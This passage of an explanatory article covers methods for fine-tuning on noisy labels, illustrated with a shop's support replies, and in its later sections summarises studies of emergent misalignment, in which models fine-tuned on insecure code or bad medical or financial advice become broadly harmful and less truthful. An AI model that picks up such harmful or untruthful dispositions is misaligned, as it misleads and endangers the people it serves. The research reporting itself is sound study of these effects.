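With q = 0.7, the exponent is 3.33, so the loss amplifies whichever answer is most common. The two-to-one majority for the old rule becomes about ten to one, and the model gives 30 days a probability of 0.91. For the password tickets, where 97 replies are correct and three each contain a different slip, the same exponent reduces the slips' combined probability to less than one in a million.

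Some robust losses preserve the influence of labels that the model has already learned. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that subtracting the average loss over all classes from any loss makes it robust to uniform noise. When applied to cross-entropy, this gives every example equal influence throughout training. The majority therefore keeps the advantage that it lost in the linear model of early learning. Keeping that advantage is useful for passwords but harmful for refunds.

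### Keeping the examples with small losses

Small-loss selection trains a network only on examples with low losses, because after a few passes through the data, mislabelled examples tend to have higher losses than correctly labelled ones. If the network's own losses determine which examples it trains on, its errors may be reinforced. Co-teaching, introduced in 2018, addresses this by training two networks together, each on the examples for which the other has a small loss.

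DivideMix, from 2020, also uses two networks, but it keeps the suspicious examples. It models the losses as two overlapping groups, treats the high-loss group as unlabelled, and trains on the networks' own predictions for those examples. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues with 50% random noise on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy reached 79.4% accuracy, a later version of co-teaching 85.7%, and DivideMix 94.6%. On the clothing photographs, DivideMix raised accuracy from 69.1% to 74.8%.

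Even when selection works, the examples it keeps for their small losses are mostly easy ones, from which the model has little left to learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, try to avoid discarding difficult but correct examples by sorting the data into three groups. Their method makes two altered versions of each picture and, for each version, keeps four running averages of past predictions, from the earliest to the most recent. An example counts as clean if its loss falls steadily across the four averages and the predictions for both versions agree. If the loss falls steadily but the predictions disagree, the method treats the example as borderline and uses generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7. If the loss doesn't fall steadily, the method ignores the label.

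Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, adapted selection to fine-tuning language models for text classification. They warn that a poor first selection can distort the losses used for the next one, so their method finds the errors before it trains the final model. It adds two small sets of LoRA weights, one steered toward memorizing clean examples and the other restricted to mislabelled ones. The second set provides a threshold for each example, so no one has to choose one by hand.

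### Holding the model to its early predictions

Liu and colleagues keep every example in training but add a term that ties the model to what it predicted earlier. Let p be the model's list of probabilities for an example and t, the target, a running average of its past predictions:

new t = β × old t + (1 − β) × p

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the target changes. Early-learning regularization then uses

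loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of ln(1 − p · t)

where p · t multiplies the two lists class by class and adds up the results, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. The logarithm falls as the predictions agree more closely with the target, so minimizing the loss rewards agreement.

Suppose a model with two classes gives the true class of a picture a probability of 0.9, the target for that class is also 0.9, and λ is 2. If the label is wrong, cross-entropy pushes the true class's score down with a gradient of 0.9. The extra term pushes it up with a gradient of 0.8, leaving a net downward push of 0.1, so the wrong label loses most of its influence. If the label is correct, cross-entropy pushes the score up with a gradient of only 0.1, but the extra term raises this to 0.9, so the example still contributes to training.

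The comparison by Liu and colleagues covers several methods with the same 34-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 40% random noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| Forward correction | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 76.7% |
| Early-learning regularization | 89.2% | 90.1% |

Cross-entropy does much better with random noise here than in Hu and Ma's experiments, probably because these figures come from a different network and a better point in training. If so, much of the benefit of a robust loss comes from preventing memorization late in training, and a support model that stops after two passes through the data would benefit less.

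Early-learning regularization handled class-dependent noise well because 60% of the labels in each affected class were still correct, so the model's early predictions were usually right. On the refund tickets, the early predictions would be wrong. When the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.67, the regularization term pushes the score of that old rule even higher.

### What a filter does to the shop's log

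Suppose the shop trains a model briefly and then discards the 600 replies with the highest losses, 600 being the true number of errors. Suppose also that the losses cover only the part of each reply that contains the answer, that colleagues gave 300 correct replies about accidental damage, and that the model has not yet learned to use the sign-off. The losses would then be roughly as follows:

| Replies | Number | Model's probability | Loss | Filter |
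|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 300 | 0.01 | 4.6 | Discards |
| Wrong warranty replies | 100 | 0.25 | 1.4 | Discards |
| Current refund rule (14 days) | 100 | 0.33 | 1.1 | Discards |
| Old refund rule (30 days) | 200 | 0.67 | 0.4 | Keeps |

The remaining 100 discards would mostly be correct replies to rare questions, which are also hard to predict.

The filter lowered the overall noise rate, the usual measure of success, from 6% to 2.1% (200 wrong replies out of the remaining 9,400), but raised it from 67% to 100% among the refund tickets. It kept the 200 outdated refund replies and discarded the 100 correct ones, so a model trained on the remaining data would give the old limit every time. A method like DivideMix could have the same effect by replacing the correct replies with its own prediction of 30 days.

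Even the scattered errors are harder to find than the table suggests. The filter can catch a misread date if the customer typed the right one, because the model predicts that the reply will repeat it. But the model cannot predict a correct tracking link, so right and wrong links both have high losses. Once the model has learned to associate the sign-off with the warranty error, replies containing both would have low losses, and the filter would keep them.

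Ranking whole replies by loss can miss factual mistakes, because a slightly unusual way of writing can raise the total loss more than a wrong number does. In the earlier example, a 60-token reply with one wrong number had a total loss of 17.1. A correct reply of the same length has a loss of 17.3 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.8. Looking for sudden rises in loss at dates, amounts and names would work better than ranking whole replies.

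### Methods for written answers

A second opinion can replace the loss as a sign of error. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, designed a procedure for fine-tuning language models on written answers:

1. The model answers each training question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. A checker compares both answers with the given label. If they are consistent, the example counts as reliable.
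3. For each of the other examples, the model answers again with the most similar reliable examples in its prompt. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one into a new label.
4. The procedure keeps the half of the new labels in which the model is most confident and fine-tunes on these and the reliable examples.

These are results for Llama 3.1 8B after two passes of training, mostly on multiple-choice or short answers:

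| Test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary, 30% noise | RobustFT, 30% noise | Ordinary, 70% noise | RobustFT, 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 67.6 |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 32.8 | 75.0 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 87.9 |

RobustFT did far better than ordinary training, but only about 1 to 4 points better than the model before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore came from not damaging what the model already knew. When the researchers simply asked the model to pick out the good training examples, its general-knowledge score fell to 59.1 at 30% noise, no better than with ordinary training. They did not test noise rates as low as the shop's 6%.

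The procedure can find errors about facts the model has learned, but Llama has no information about the shop's refund limit. If it predicts 30 days, a common period, the checker will accept the 200 outdated replies as reliable and flag the 100 correct ones. Step 3 will then retrieve similar tickets marked reliable, all of which contain "30 days", and may rewrite the correct replies to match.

A second model can avoid this only if it has information from outside the log. The judge that Stoianov and colleagues used to filter training answers had access to the bank's documents. Given the current refund policy, a judge like this could reject all 200 outdated replies, however common they are. It would still need the shipping records to catch a wrong tracking link.

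### Whether these methods prevent a disposition

Studies of noise-resistant training normally measure accuracy on the trained task, so they may miss other effects on the model's behavior. A method that suppresses scattered errors should also suppress any broader tendency the model would learn from them, but the model may still learn the style of the text that contains them. In a hurried reply, for example, the model might assign a probability of 0.01 to a wrong date and 0.3 to a curt phrase. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reduces the date's gradient to 4% of its value under standard cross-entropy, and the phrase's to 43%. The model could then learn to write like a careless agent without learning that agent's particular mistakes.

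Partial filtering can strengthen a trigger, such as a sign-off, that the model associates with wrong replies. This can happen when filtering removes most but not all of one agent's wrong replies, because those that remain then contrast with a larger share of correct replies.

The length of training offers a more direct test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored how harmful the completions were. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

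GPT-4o became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-trained models, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

The researchers also saved the open models at intervals during training. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved version whose misalignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code model. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. The researchers did not have access to saved versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

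The results were much less reassuring for models trained on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Some test sentences concern people's safety, which overlaps with medical advice, so part of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a broader change in the model.

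After training on code, 13 runs scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That is nearly twice the number that became misaligned. Stopping training early prevented the decline in 11 of the 13. A model can therefore become less truthful without becoming malicious, and testing only for malice would not reveal this.

A nonsignificant difference also does not prove that a model is safe. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the secure-code model, but the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version.

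### How far the two studies of training conflict

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* seems to show the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. None of the schedules led to better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss.

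With only 24 test questions, the researchers found gaps of 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest gaps shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so the early differences were mostly chance. On a set of 320 questions about harmful behaviour, alignment got worse fairly steadily as training loss fell, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers add in their slides that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions, so this is not evidence that no better solution exists.

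Much of the conflict arises because one comparison measures learning by skill and the other by loss. Suppose a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 during training, the model has learned 93% of the skill by the time the loss reaches 1.2, and misalignment appears only after that. Schreiber and Goldstein would call this misalignment avoidable, because the skill is nearly complete at 1.2. The comparison of schedules would not count the version at 1.2 as a success, because its loss is higher than the finished model's. Early stopping improves behaviour by giving up some fit to the training data, whereas the schedules were an attempt to improve behaviour without giving up any.

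The training data also differed. Risky financial advice is more like bad medical advice than like insecure code, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment from medical advice arrived long before the task was complete, so the two studies agree fairly well about advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* concludes more broadly that misalignment is an avoidable result of training too long. That conclusion remains in dispute, and the evidence supports it for code but not for advice.

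*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a further reason not to generalize from code. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment. The researchers also took the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less so. The earlier study that removed a small set of weights found more in common between different kinds of harmful data, so how much of the mechanism they share is unsettled.

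The medical and financial results are more relevant because support replies are a form of advice. But in those experiments, learning the task meant learning to give harmful advice, whereas a model can learn to answer the shop's tickets well without fitting the wrong replies.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a small test that trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets led to some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers led to more. Choosing better answers therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it, which fits OpenAI's finding that human-written text can disturb a model even when its content is sound. Filtering out wrong labels would not prevent the misalignment that comes from sound text.
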